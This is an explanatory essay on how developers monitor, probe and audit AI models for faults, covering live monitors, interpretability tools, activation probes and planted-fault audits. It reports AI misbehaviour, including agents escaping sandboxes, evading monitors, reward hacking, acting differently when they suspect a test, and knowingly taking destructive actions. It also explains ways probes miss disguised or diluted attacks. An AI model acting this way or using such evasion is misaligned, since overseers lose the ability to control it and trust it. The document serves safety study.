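OpenAI had already strengthened its monitors in response to the Hugging Face incident when it replayed it. A developer is unlikely to settle on a system that still misses the incident it was strengthened to catch. The replay was therefore likely to succeed whether or not the system was good at catching new incidents, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1. Catching the September escape is stronger evidence, because nobody had designed the monitors around it. If a good monitor catches 90 per cent of new incidents and a poor one catches 30 per cent, a single live catch triples the odds that the monitor is good.

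The replay also didn't test how agents or people would respond to the monitor. The recorded agents couldn't react to being monitored, and nobody had to notice the alert among many others, decide that it was real and stop the agents, as people did in September. OpenAI ran the replay itself and has published no independent validation, as Diario TI points out.

A replay still has some value, because a failure would have been strong evidence against the monitors. It also lets a developer measure how long the monitors take to raise an alert, and measure again whenever the monitors change. A replay is more informative when it uses recorded incidents that the developer set aside and didn't look at while building the monitors.

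A single live catch can't rule out, at the usual level of confidence, that a monitor catches only 5 per cent of incidents, because such a monitor would still have a 5 per cent chance of catching that one. To show at the same level that it detects at least 90 per cent, a monitor would have to catch 29 independent incidents in a row. The developer would also need to know of every incident, including those the monitor missed. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research found gaps in an earlier version of OpenAI's monitoring, according to Diario TI.

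Detection may also get worse as access widens. NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI has adapted its monitoring system for some outside use of its most capable models, but doesn't routinely pass flagged cases from that use to its own staff. The system can pause a conversation and show the user why, and business customers can send alerts to their own security teams. This protects an honest user from a misbehaving agent, but a user who wants the harmful result has no reason to report it. Promises to some customers not to keep their data can also limit the context available to the monitors. The final stage of a release supplies by far the most interactions. But if the monitors there catch only one incident in 100, four billion interactions with no detected incident give no tighter an upper bound on the incident rate than 40 million would under perfect monitoring.

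### Who bears the risk

Advocates of learning through release argue that nothing can substitute for it. OpenAI maintains that "unknown unknowns" arise only when a model is exposed to the full range of real use. Its experience with the long-running model supports this, since a few weeks of limited use revealed what the company's tests had missed. Another year in the laboratory would produce more tests, but only for failures that somebody had already imagined.

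The objection is that the test then exposes the public to risks it hasn't agreed to. Patients in a drug trial consent to the risk, but Hugging Face hadn't consented and wasn't even using the model. Its case also shows that keeping a model in-house doesn't confine the risk to the developer.

People outside the AI companies can't easily judge how much risk they bear. Mother Jones' *Rest assured* (2026), citing a report by Axios, says that OpenAI and Anthropic are investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models bypassed monitors and guardrails during internal safety testing. None of these incidents is known to have caused tangible harm, but most of the results aren't public. We can't calculate a harm rate from the number of incidents because nobody has said how many interactions it came from or how many incidents the monitors missed.

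Disclosure can also be slow. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* reports that one incident OpenAI made public in September 2026 had happened in October 2025. According to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*, OpenAI admitted that it had often waited to collect several cases into one report, and it introduced a framework for publishing them sooner, even before it has a fix. During the 11-month delay, other developers with similar agents couldn't learn from the failure, and their users remained exposed to it.

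Despite this objection, staged release is still reasonable when the possible harms are small, quickly noticed and reversible, such as a coding agent ignoring an instruction. Releasing to everyone at once would expose more people, and not releasing at all would deny them the model's benefits to avoid failures they might gladly tolerate. But the objection is decisive when a harm could kill many people. The developer then needs its evidence before giving any outsider access, and a period without incidents after release, however long, can't make up for not having had that evidence.

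## How interpretability is used to check models before and during deployment

Tests and live monitoring can find a fault only after some input has triggered it. Interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, might find one sooner. Suppose a coding model inserts a security hole whenever a request mentions a certain company, and no tester ever mentions that company. The tests won't reveal the fault. But if some trace of the tendency is present in the model's internal activity during other requests, a researcher who can read that activity might find the fault without knowing the trigger.

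Researchers hope to find an internal measurement that differs between a model with the fault and a model without it, even on inputs that cause no harm. Such a measurement would give evidence about whether a model has the fault, even if the two models behaved identically in every test. It may not exist, because internal activity depends on the input, and a mechanism that stays wholly inactive until its trigger appears can't be detected from activity on other inputs. Researchers would then have to recognise the mechanism in the model's weights, but most current methods examine activity.

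*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, points out that developers specify how a model learns but not what it learns. It also says it is unclear whether current methods are good enough to catch the failures that behavioural tests miss.

### What researchers can read inside a model

A language model turns each token into a long list of numbers and revises that list in dozens of layers. Researchers call these numbers activations, and anyone with access to the model can record all of them. Working out what they mean is harder, because a single number rarely stands for one thing. However, a concept often corresponds to a particular combination of the numbers, called a direction.

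A researcher measures how strongly a concept is present by multiplying each activation by the matching number in the concept's direction and adding up the products. Suppose a toy model has three activations, and the direction for "deception" is (0.6, 0.8, 0). Activations of (2, 1, 5) give a score of 2.0, and activations of (−1, 0.5, 5) give −0.2. The third activation is the largest in both cases but doesn't affect the score, because the third number in the direction is 0.

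If researchers know which concept they want, they can find its direction by comparing activations on texts that contain the concept with activations on texts that don't. An auditor looking for an unknown fault doesn't have that option. Sparse autoencoders can help here. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that learns to rewrite each list of activations h as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

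h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_m d_m

Here b is a constant, the d's are the directions, and the f's are their strengths, nearly all of which are zero for any given token. Training penalises reconstruction errors and the use of too many directions. Researchers call each direction a feature and usually name it by reading the passages in which it is most active. By mid-2024 they were extracting features from models with billions of parameters. Barez and colleagues list several failures of the method: some features never become active, some duplicate one another, and some change when training starts from a different random seed. Another training run might therefore produce a different dictionary, and so a different description of the model's activity.

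A concept can also be present in the activations without affecting what the model does. To test whether it has an effect, researchers can remove the concept by subtracting the part of the activation h that lies along the concept's direction d, h′ = h − (h · d)d, where d has length 1. Or they can add more of the concept, h′ = h + αd, which they call steering. If the behaviour then changes, the direction probably contributes to it. Careful researchers also add or remove random directions of the same size, because any large disturbance can make a model behave oddly.

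### Searching for planted faults

The best-known test of whether these methods can find faults comes from *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (March 2025). Marks, Treutlein and colleagues planted a fault in a language model and asked four teams, who didn't know what it was, to find it. Developers often train language models with a reward model, a program that scores their answers. The researchers had trained their model to exploit errors that such programs supposedly make, so that it pursued high scores at the expense of good answers.

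Three of the four teams could inspect the model's weights and training data, and all three found the hidden objective. They used sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and ordinary attempts to provoke the behaviour. The fourth team could only send prompts and read the answers, and it did not find the objective.

This was a proper positive control, with auditors who didn't know the answer, and it is good evidence that access matters. It is weaker evidence for interpretability in particular, because the successful teams had the training data as well as the weights. Three successes out of three are also compatible with a true success rate as low as 29 per cent. All the teams examined the same model, so their results provide little evidence about other faults, especially accidental ones that no document in the training data would reveal.

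Developers can use the same tools earlier, on the data that would teach a model the fault. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) study preference data, which consists of pairs of answers with one marked as better. They look for sparse-autoencoder features that are reliably more active in the preferred answers, since a model trained on those pairs may learn to produce more of whatever the features represent. Using this method, they found that training on Dolci, a widely used open dataset, left a model easier to jailbreak than before.

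They also altered 5 per cent of the data at two training stages to give Llama-3.1-8B an unwanted trait, such as overconfidence or avoidance of conflict, then tried four ways of preventing the model from learning it. The first was to reduce the reward for answers that expressed the trait. The corrected reward is r′ = r − λs, where r is the original reward, s measures how strongly the answer expresses the trait, and λ sets the strength of the correction. The other three were to steer the model towards the trait during training, to ask for the trait in the training prompts, and to delete the tokens that carried it. Steering and prompting work because the model doesn't need to learn a trait that the steering or prompt already supplies. All four methods substantially reduced the traits, although deleting tokens was less reliable for traits spread thinly over a whole answer.

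Bhalla and colleagues knew which trait they had planted and had built a direction for it from separate examples. Their experiment therefore tested only whether a known trait could be corrected. An auditor in the position of the teams in Marks and colleagues' study would first have to discover which trait to correct.

### Reading words that the model hasn't written

In July 2026, researchers at Anthropic published the Jacobian lens, a method that describes a model's internal state in words (Gurnee, Sofroniew et al., 2026, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*). It improves on an older method, the logit lens, which takes the state at an intermediate layer and applies the matrix that the model uses at the end to choose its next token. The logit lens gives unintelligible results in the earlier layers because the model encodes information differently there.

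The new method corrects for the difference. A Jacobian is a table that records how much each number in the final state would change if each number in the intermediate state changed slightly. For each layer ℓ, the researchers average these tables over a thousand prompts:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

where t is the position of the token under study and t′ is that position or any later one. They then apply the average to the state h_ℓ:

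lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

Here norm rescales the result, W_U is the model's final matrix, and softmax turns the results into positive scores that add up to 1. The output is a ranked list of the words that this state would tend to make the model write, now or later. Averaging is essential because, on a single prompt, the table mixes the model's general tendency to mention a concept with how it is using the concept at that moment.

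When Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect, it wrote only the count. The lens also produced "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. In safety tests, the lens produced words such as "leverage", "manipulation" and "panic", even when the model's text gave no hint of them. The researchers also used it on two models with planted faults. One had learned to appease the biases of reward models, much like the model in Marks and colleagues' audit, and the lens produced "reward" and "bias". The other tended to write malicious code, and the lens produced "secretly" and "trick".

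Unlike a sparse autoencoder, the lens does not require the auditor to name features. It also concentrates on a part of the model's activity that seems to matter for deliberate reasoning. When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed the representations that the lens reads, the model still wrote fluently and drew many automatic inferences, but it struggled with more complex reasoning. They also trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. Its behaviour improved in uninterrupted conversations too, and most of the improvement disappeared when they removed the representations that the training had added. These results are causal evidence that what the lens reads affects what the model does.

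The lens would therefore probably reveal a scheme that the model has to work out step by step, but it might not reveal a bad habit that runs automatically. It covers only concepts that fit in a single token, unless researchers extend it, and its results are mostly noise in about the first third of the layers. Gurnee and colleagues describe it as approximate and incomplete.

Nobody can calculate a detection rate from the two planted faults. Someone who already knows that the model writes malicious code can easily interpret the word "trick". An auditor who doesn't know this will also see "trick" in harmless models, perhaps because a user has asked about card games, and so needs to know how much more often it appears in faulty ones.

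### Internal analyses in Anthropic's system cards

Developers report their tests of a new model in a system card. Anthropic first used mechanistic interpretability tools in the card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, in September 2025. The most useful experiment in its cards addresses evaluation awareness. Researchers find the representations that are active when a model classifies its situation as a test, suppress them, and rerun the tests to see whether the model behaves worse.

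Suppressing Claude Opus 4.6's suspicion that it was being tested modestly increased some kinds of misbehaviour, mainly going along with harmful system prompts and helping with misuse, and had little effect on other tests. thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes two explanations from Anthropic. The model may be more willing to help with misuse in real use than the tests suggest. Alternatively, wondering whether a request is a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse, in which case it would also do so in real use. For example, a self-described toxicologist who asks for a poison recipe could make the model suspect both a test and misuse, and an intervention that removes one suspicion might remove the other.

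These explanations have opposite implications for safety. thezvi thinks it shouldn't be hard to find out which is right, and one way would be to check whether the same representations become active during genuine attempts at misuse. The results are also hard to interpret because suppression made the model mention tests less often but, by at least some measures, had little effect on its unspoken awareness of being tested. The experiment may therefore have compared full awareness with slightly reduced awareness and understated what the model would do with none.

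Anthropic repeated the experiment on Opus 4.7 and found a slightly larger effect on deception and on the omission of important facts than in earlier models, though it still called the effect modest. Gurnee and colleagues got a more striking result. In some safety tests, their lens produced the words "fake" and "fictional", and removing those representations from the model could bring out malicious behaviour that it had not otherwise shown. This comes closest so far to the hope stated at the start of the section, since the unmodified model would have passed those tests. However, the researchers had to alter the model to see the fault, and users will interact with the unaltered version.

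Internal analysis can also help explain misbehaviour that tests have already found. The June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5 reports that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goal. According to Anthropic, the model's internal activity indicates that it is aware these actions are transgressive as it takes them. Transcripts might look the same whether a model fails to notice a boundary or notices it and crosses it anyway. Clearer instructions might help in the first case but will do little in the second.

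So far, Anthropic's overall risk assessment seems to have changed more in response to models' behaviour than to evidence from their internals. Its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised the estimated risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after recent disclosures of incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

The newest models show why developers would like to rely more on internal evidence. Anthropic tested Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, on more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox. The model could solve most of them only by escaping. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1 per cent of the scenarios, compared with 21 per cent for Mythos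 5.1 and 39 per cent for Mythos 5. But Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 said they suspected they were being tested more often than any other recent Claude model did. The fall in escapes could mean that the model is better behaved, better at spotting tests, or both.

Anthropic acknowledges that the suspicion makes real behaviour harder to predict, but says it also relies on monitoring during training, reviews of internal transcripts, outside testing and interpretability research. There is no formula for combining all this into a verdict. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi describes Anthropic's marginal risk decisions as "a function of vibes", but tentatively agrees that the risk of misalignment is still low.

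### How an activation probe works

Nobody can study each of a billion conversations a day this way, so during deployment developers rely on activation probes, each of which checks for one thing.

To train a probe, a developer collects examples with labels, such as requests for help with a cyberattack and harmless requests about programming. The developer runs them through the model, records the activations, and adjusts a list of weights w and a constant b until the probe separates the two groups as well as it can. In the simplest version, with x_j for the activations at token j of a text with n tokens, the probe computes

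p = σ((1/n) Σ w · x_j + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

and raises an alarm if p exceeds a threshold τ. If b is −4, an average score of 2 gives p = 0.12 and an average score of 6 gives p = 0.88, so with a threshold of 0.5 only the second text would raise an alarm. A higher threshold reduces false alarms but lets more attacks through.

A probe takes almost no extra computation to run because it uses activations the model has already computed to write its answer. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) estimates that a probe on every layer of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate small language model with four billion parameters would need about eight billion operations per token, over 20,000 times as many.

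Averaging a probe's scores over a long text can hide a short harmful request. Suppose the request's 20 tokens each score 6, and the surrounding 900,000 tokens of computer code score zero. The average is about 0.0001, so the probe misses the request. Averaging over short stretches and keeping the highest result would still give 6 in this case, but it can also produce more false alarms, because a long text contains hundreds of thousands of stretches and one may score highly by accident.

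A probe that monitors an answer as the model writes it has a related problem, because a single odd token could stop a harmless reply. Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic therefore average the scores over 16 successive tokens during training. They also give the most weight to the tokens that look most harmful, so that the probe doesn't learn to flag a harmless opening just because harmful text follows it.

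### How well probes perform

Google DeepMind has published the most detailed measurements. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) compares probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash, trained to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, with language models instructed to do the same job. The researchers set one threshold per probe for all types of prompt, giving false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as much weight as missed attacks. The language models gave a verdict directly, so they had no threshold. The long prompts contained harmless code, and those in the harmless set averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

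| Type of prompt | Simple averaging probe | Probe chosen for further study | Gemini 2.5 Flash as classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| **False alarms** | | | |
| Ordinary short prompts | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless questions about security | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Long harmless prompts | 0.5% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| **Missed attacks** | | | |
| Short attacks | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks inside long prompts | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
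| Attacks built up over several turns | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Known jailbreaks | 70.5% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Attacks disguised by another model | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The simple probe missed nearly every attack inside a long prompt, as expected from the arithmetic above. The chosen probe, which takes the highest result from stretches of ten tokens, missed only 3 per cent. It was trained without any long prompts, which is useful because training on them cost 22 times as much. Another design missed 0.8 per cent of the known jailbreaks but raised false alarms on 44 per cent of the long harmless prompts.

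The last row matters most for misuse. Another language model had rewritten each attack as a story that concealed the request. The probe missed more than two in five of these attacks, even though the rewriting model didn't adapt to the probe's responses, as a determined attacker would. Kramár and colleagues say that their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks and that robust defences that need little compute remain an open problem.

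They got their best results from a cascade, in which the probe classifies the clear cases and passes the uncertain ones to a language model. A cascade that used Gemini 2.5 Flash about 8 per cent of the time made fewer errors, by the researchers' weighted measure, than either the probe or Flash alone. They also report that a cascade could outperform running Flash on everything, at about a fiftieth of the cost. The margins of error were wide and mostly overlapped, so the saving is much more certain than the gain in accuracy. Google has since used the findings to put probes into public versions of Gemini, but the percentages in the table come from prepared test sets, not from public traffic.

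The best figures for live traffic come from Anthropic. Cunningham and colleagues ran a cascade on conversations with Claude Sonnet 4.5 throughout December 2025 and recorded what it would have blocked. The probe passed about 5.5 per cent of traffic to a language model trained as a classifier, and together they would have refused 0.05 per cent. The cascade needed about a fortieth of the computing power required to run a language model on every exchange.

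To test its safeguards, Anthropic paid red-teamers to look for jailbreaks that would get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In about 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts, they found one serious vulnerability, meaning an attack that got answers to more than five of the questions, each at least half as thorough as an unguarded model's. Red-teamers had found 13 in 695,000 attempts against the previous generation of safeguards.

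The counts of serious vulnerabilities are too small to establish Cunningham and colleagues' conclusion that the new system is the most robust they have tested. If it were no better than the previous generation, 198,000 attempts would turn up about 3.7 serious vulnerabilities on average, and there would be a 12 per cent chance of finding one or none. If it were no better than an intermediate version that used no probe, that chance would be nearly even. Both calculations treat attempts as independent, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The results do support the claim that, with the probe, the system needs only an eighth of the compute of the intermediate version and is not obviously weaker.

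No red-teamer found a universal jailbreak that answered all eight questions in that much detail. Red-teamers had also found none for the intermediate version, but experts outside the paid programme later found some, using automated tools and considerable effort.

OpenAI uses the same general design to monitor its own agents for misalignment as well as misuse. Its post *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes probes that run on every token the model produces and pass suspicious activity to increasingly powerful automated investigators. The company estimates that this monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing power that the monitored models use. Probes need so little computing power that nearly all of the overhead presumably comes from the investigators, which examine tool use, reasoning and whole sessions. The post gives no detection or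 false-alarm rates, so we can't compare OpenAI's probes with Google's or Anthropic's.

### Why most alarms are false

Even an excellent probe raises mostly false alarms when the harm is rare. Suppose a probe catches 99 per cent of harmful exchanges and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of harmless ones, which is much better than any result in the table. Suppose also that one exchange in a million is harmful. In a billion exchanges the numbers are:

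| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 harmful exchanges | 990 | 10 |
| 999,999,000 harmless exchanges | about 1,000,000 | about 999 million |

About 1,000 alarms are false for every one that is true. An alarm is still strong evidence, since it multiplies the odds that an exchange is harmful by 990, but that only raises them from one in a million to about one in 1,000. With the error rates that Kramár and colleagues measured on short prompts, more than 7,000 alarms would be false for every true one.

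This is why developers put a second classifier behind the probe. If it confirms 95 per cent of the true alarms and only 0.1 per cent of the false ones, about 940 true and 1,000 false alarms remain, few enough for a team to check. But the probe has already flagged the harmless exchanges that reach the second classifier, so they may be harder to tell from harmful ones. If the second classifier also flags 10 per cent of them, 100,000 false alarms remain. It therefore helps if the two classifiers make different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues found that the scores of a probe and a language model agreed less closely than those of two language models. They measured this on attempted jailbreaks, so it is better evidence about missed attacks than about false alarms.

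A developer can tolerate more false alarms when an alarm triggers a refusal than when a person has to investigate it. At a billion exchanges a day, Anthropic's 0.05 per cent refusal rate would mean 500,000 refusals, and if one exchange in a million were harmful, at least 99.8 per cent of those refusals would be mistakes. A user who is wrongly refused can rephrase the question or use another model, but a security team that had to investigate 500,000 alerts a day would soon ignore them.

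The same arithmetic makes it hard to judge a classifier by how much it blocks, and only tests with known attacks can show whether a new version misses more of them. According to Help Net Security, Anthropic recorded about 55 per cent fewer blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1 in early testing, and says that the safeguards are just as robust. If harmful requests are rare, nearly all of the blocks that disappeared were on harmless requests. But the drop would be about the same size if the new classifiers also missed half of the attacks that the old ones caught, because those attacks would be a tiny share of all blocks.

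A developer also can't tell from the number of alarms whether harm is becoming more common. In the example with a billion exchanges, if harmful ones doubled from 1,000 to 2,000, the number of alarms would rise by only 0.1 per cent. A busy day, or a news story that prompted many harmless questions about hacking, would have a larger effect.

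## How much confidence interpretability can add

Researchers broadly agree that reading a model's internals can help find faults, but they disagree about how much a developer can conclude when the search finds nothing.

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, hopes for a kind of brain scan for AI models that would probably reveal a wide range of problems, including tendencies to lie or seek power and weaknesses that jailbreaks exploit. He would "bet strongly" on interpretability reaching this point within five to ten years, and Anthropic's goal was for it to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He argues mainly that behaviour is poor evidence of honesty, because a deceptive model would behave well on purpose. He compares relying on behaviour to asking someone whether they are a terrorist.

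Anthropic still seems some way from that goal, judging by its researchers' caveats about the Jacobian lens and the range of other evidence it relied on for Mythos 5.2.

A more modest view, that interpretability is worth having as one layer of defence but won't reliably detect deception on its own, has gained ground at Google DeepMind. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, call this shift a "pragmatic turn". They cite a December 2025 statement by Neel Nanda and colleagues, and studies in which sparse autoencoders did worse than simple probes on practical tasks.

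Sceptics argue that people who distrust behavioural tests often don't hold interpretability to the same standard. Current methods miss features, and researchers have no ground truth to measure progress against. Models also seem to contain many messy special-case rules alongside the structures researchers can describe. A very capable model might even learn to compute in ways the tools can't read. Sceptics still want to use probes as a first filter, since they take little compute. They also want to use internal evidence to suggest explanations for strange behaviour, and then check those explanations with other methods.

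Defenders of interpretability reply that a safe model and a dangerous one might behave identically in every test, so only internal evidence could tell them apart. This is a good reason to collect internal evidence, but it doesn't show that the evidence is strong. Some add that developers don't need a full inventory of a model's concepts, only a sign of whether deception is rising or falling from one model to the next. But, as with live monitoring, a drop in detected deception could also mean that the detector is missing more of it. AI systems may also speed up interpretability research enormously, which makes pessimism about the field's long-term prospects risky, but possible future progress can't support a claim about a model on sale today.

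### Finding a fault, explaining it and ruling it out

Much of this disagreement comes from treating three claims as one: that a model has a fault, that a known fault has a particular cause, and that a model has no fault.

An auditor needs only one good lead to show that a model has a fault. The tool that supplies the lead can be unreliable, because the auditor can check the lead by testing the model. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained a model to be sceptical of AI regulation when discussing specific legislation, then had an automated investigator look for the fault. The investigator identified it in one of 16 attempts when it could only chat with the model. When it also had a sparse autoencoder, which found features related to AI governance, it questioned the model about policy and identified the fault in eight of 16 attempts.

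Researchers can explain a known fault by starting from the behaviour and looking for its cause. Seth and Sankarapu cite a study of reasoning models in which a probe showed the intention to refuse dropping sharply just before the answer. They call this state invisible to anyone who sees only the output, though a tester could still see whether the model went on to comply. The probe also shows where the refusal failed, which should help developers fix the fault.

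The cause of a model's behaviour can be uncertain even when the behaviour itself is easy to observe. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) discuss a model that summarised loan applications. Its training rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, but a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe disfavoured applicants in more critical language. It might have planned to hide the bias, or it might have learned to use this language as a reflex, without being aware of the reason.

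That a model has no fault is by far the hardest of the three claims to show, because the auditor must know that the search would have found any fault that existed.

### Why absence is hard to show

Auditors can examine only the concepts they have found. Amodei reports that Anthropic found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but he thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. The number is so high because of superposition, in which each neuron helps represent many concepts, so a model can represent more concepts than it has neurons. If Amodei's estimate is right, the known features cover at most about 3 per cent of the total. A serious fault might involve prominent concepts that researchers find early, but auditors can't assume that it will.

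A sparse autoencoder also leaves something out of every activation it describes. The activation is h = ĥ + e, where ĥ is the sum of the features and e is the error. The auditor reads ĥ, but the model computes with h, so a small error can matter when a decision is close. Suppose a model complies with a dangerous request whenever some internal score is above zero. If ĥ contributes −0.1 and e contributes 0.2, the score is 0.1 and the model complies, although an auditor reading the features would expect it to refuse.

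In principle, researchers could discard e and run the model on ĥ alone. But they would then deploy a different, probably less capable model, and some features might still not mean what their labels suggest.

Further training can make an existing probe unreliable. A probe measures one direction in the model's activations, and an update may move the concept elsewhere. If developers train the model not to trigger the probe, the model may learn to avoid that direction while keeping the fault. A low probe reading would then be almost no evidence that the fault is gone.

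The deepest difficulty is the lack of ground truth, because researchers can't measure how often a detector finds deception without examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. Smith and colleagues argue that researchers don't yet have such examples for strategic deception, in which a system systematically tries to cause a false belief in order to achieve something. A poker player who bluffs is being strategic because he acts on what he expects his opponent to believe, whereas an opossum plays dead by instinct. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice is probably more like the opossum.

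Researchers can test whether a model is deceiving deliberately or has only learned a habit by changing what it believes about its audience. Smith and colleagues compare this to watching a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden. If the dog keeps whining at an owner who is clearly sceptical, it has probably just learned that whining opens doors. Such experiments take work, and their results can be hard to interpret. Many test scenarios ask a model to play a deceptive character, which may not involve intent to deceive. A prompt may also change what the model believes, so that a statement that looks like a lie is sincere.

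These doubts apply to some of the best published results. According to Seth and Sankarapu, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues built probes in 2025 that caught 95 to 99 per cent of deceptive responses with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. Smith and colleagues, who include Bilal Chughtai, a co-author of the probe study, list it among those that used fictional scenarios to encourage deception. The probes may work just as well on a model that deceives people for its own ends, but these results can't show that they do.

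Smith and colleagues consider several ways around the problem, such as detecting statements the model believes to be false, whatever its intent, or taking labels from its chain of thought. They think these approaches are valuable but not sufficient alone. They also note that many of the same problems affect methods that don't look inside the model, such as asking it whether it has just lied.

### What a clean audit is worth

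These uncertainties affect how much a clean audit should raise confidence in a model. Suppose an audit finds 75 per cent of planted faults and raises a false alarm on 10 per cent of harmless models. If it finds natural faults at the same rate, a faulty model has a 25 per cent chance of passing, and a harmless one has a 90 per cent chance. A clean audit then multiplies the odds that the model is harmless by the likelihood ratio, 0.90/0.25, or 3.6. If the audit finds only 20 per cent of natural faults, the ratio is 0.90/0.80, or about 1.1.

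The table shows how likely a model is to be faulty after a clean audit, if the chance was put at 10 per cent beforehand. The false-alarm rate is 10 per cent throughout.

| Share of faults the audit finds | Shift in the odds towards safety | Remaining chance of a fault |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.1 | 9.0% |
| 50% | 1.8 | 5.8% |
| 75% | 3.6 | 3.0% |
| 90% | 9 | 1.2% |
| 99% | 90 | 0.1% |

An audit that found 75 per cent of faults would detect most of them, so Anthropic could meet its 2027 goal with a tool whose clean results shifted the odds of a fault less than fourfold. A hundredfold shift would require the audit to find 99.1 per cent of faults. By the rule of three, demonstrating that rate would require the audit to find every one of about 330 independent planted faults.

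The same tool can be much better at showing that a fault exists than at showing that none does. With the 75 per cent detection rate, an alarm raises the odds of a fault by a factor of 7.5, while a clean audit lowers them by a factor of 3.6. Removing all false alarms would make an alarm conclusive, but a clean audit would still lower the odds by only a factor of 4.

Someone unsure whether real faults resemble planted ones should average the detection rates, not the factors. If 75 and 20 per cent seem equally likely, the average is 47.5 per cent and a clean audit gives a factor of 1.7. The audit's value depends mainly on how well planted faults represent real ones.

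### Whether planted faults resemble real ones

The evidence so far is mostly about whether one kind of planted fault resembles another. Sheshadri and colleagues made 56 faulty versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. They used 14 behaviours, including flattery, invented citations and a hidden preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. They planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on documents describing it or on conversations demonstrating it. They then trained the models not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method.

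The investigator was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, with a chat interface and, in most runs, one additional tool. It succeeded if any of its ten final guesses matched the planted behaviour. Its success rate, averaged across tools, was 51.3 per cent on models that had learned the behaviour from documents and received the weaker training against confession, and 22.2 per cent on models that had learned it from conversations and received the stronger training.

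On the easier models, one tool found 86.6 per cent of the faults by giving the target model many opening passages to continue as plain text, outside the chat format. On the hardest group, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. If we again assume a false-alarm rate of 10 per cent, a clean audit would multiply the odds that a model has no fault by 6.7 at a detection rate of 86.6 per cent, but by only 1.2 at a rate of 22.2 per cent. Both groups had the same 14 behaviours, so changing only the training would remove most of the audit's value.

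Every model in the benchmark has a planted fault, so the benchmark can't show how often the investigator would flag a harmless model, and the false-alarm rate has to be assumed. False alarms are a real risk, since one technique meant to make the models more honest often led them to report misalignment they didn't have.

Tools that read or altered the models' internals gave disappointing results, raising success from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on the easiest group but lowering it by nearly four points on models with the stronger training against confession. The investigator was probably partly to blame, and a more capable one might have made better use of the same evidence. For example, one model cheated on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the answers to the test cases. The sparse autoencoder turned up features about the format of competitive programming problems, but the investigator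 kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

Natural faults may be harder to find than any of these. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that narrow training of this kind changes a small, interpretable part of a model's representations, whereas a natural fault may be more spread out. Some natural faults will be easy to find because they appear in ordinary answers, as flattery did when the investigator reliably found it just by chatting. But developers are likely to catch those faults without an audit.

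Developers don't yet have a record of how audits perform on faults that nobody planted. They could collect one by giving auditors a model with a natural fault that was already discovered in use, without telling them what the fault is. They could also record their audit findings before each release and compare them with the faults that users later discover. Until they have such a record, a factor like 3.6 describes the audit's performance on planted faults and shouldn't be used for a real model.

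### When internal evidence adds something new

A model has usually passed many behavioural tests before it is audited, so the audit's value depends on how many faults it would find that those tests missed.

Suppose that of 100 faulty models, behavioural tests catch 50 and an audit would catch 75. If the two methods miss faults independently, the audit catches three-quarters of the faulty models that passed the tests, and a clean result still multiplies the odds that a model is sound by 3.6. But if the audit catches all 50 that the tests caught, it catches only 25 of the other 50, or half, and the factor falls to 1.8.

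Sheshadri and colleagues' results suggest some overlap. The stronger training against confession targeted what the models would admit in conversation, but it also removed the benefit of the internal tools.

Internal evidence is more likely to be independent of behavioural tests when the auditor can detect a fault without first triggering it. Recording activations only on the prompts from those tests makes the evidence less independent, because both methods may lack the input that would expose the fault. Errors in behavioural evidence can also affect a probe. If the apparently honest answers used to train it include undetected lies, the probe will learn to classify those lies as honest.

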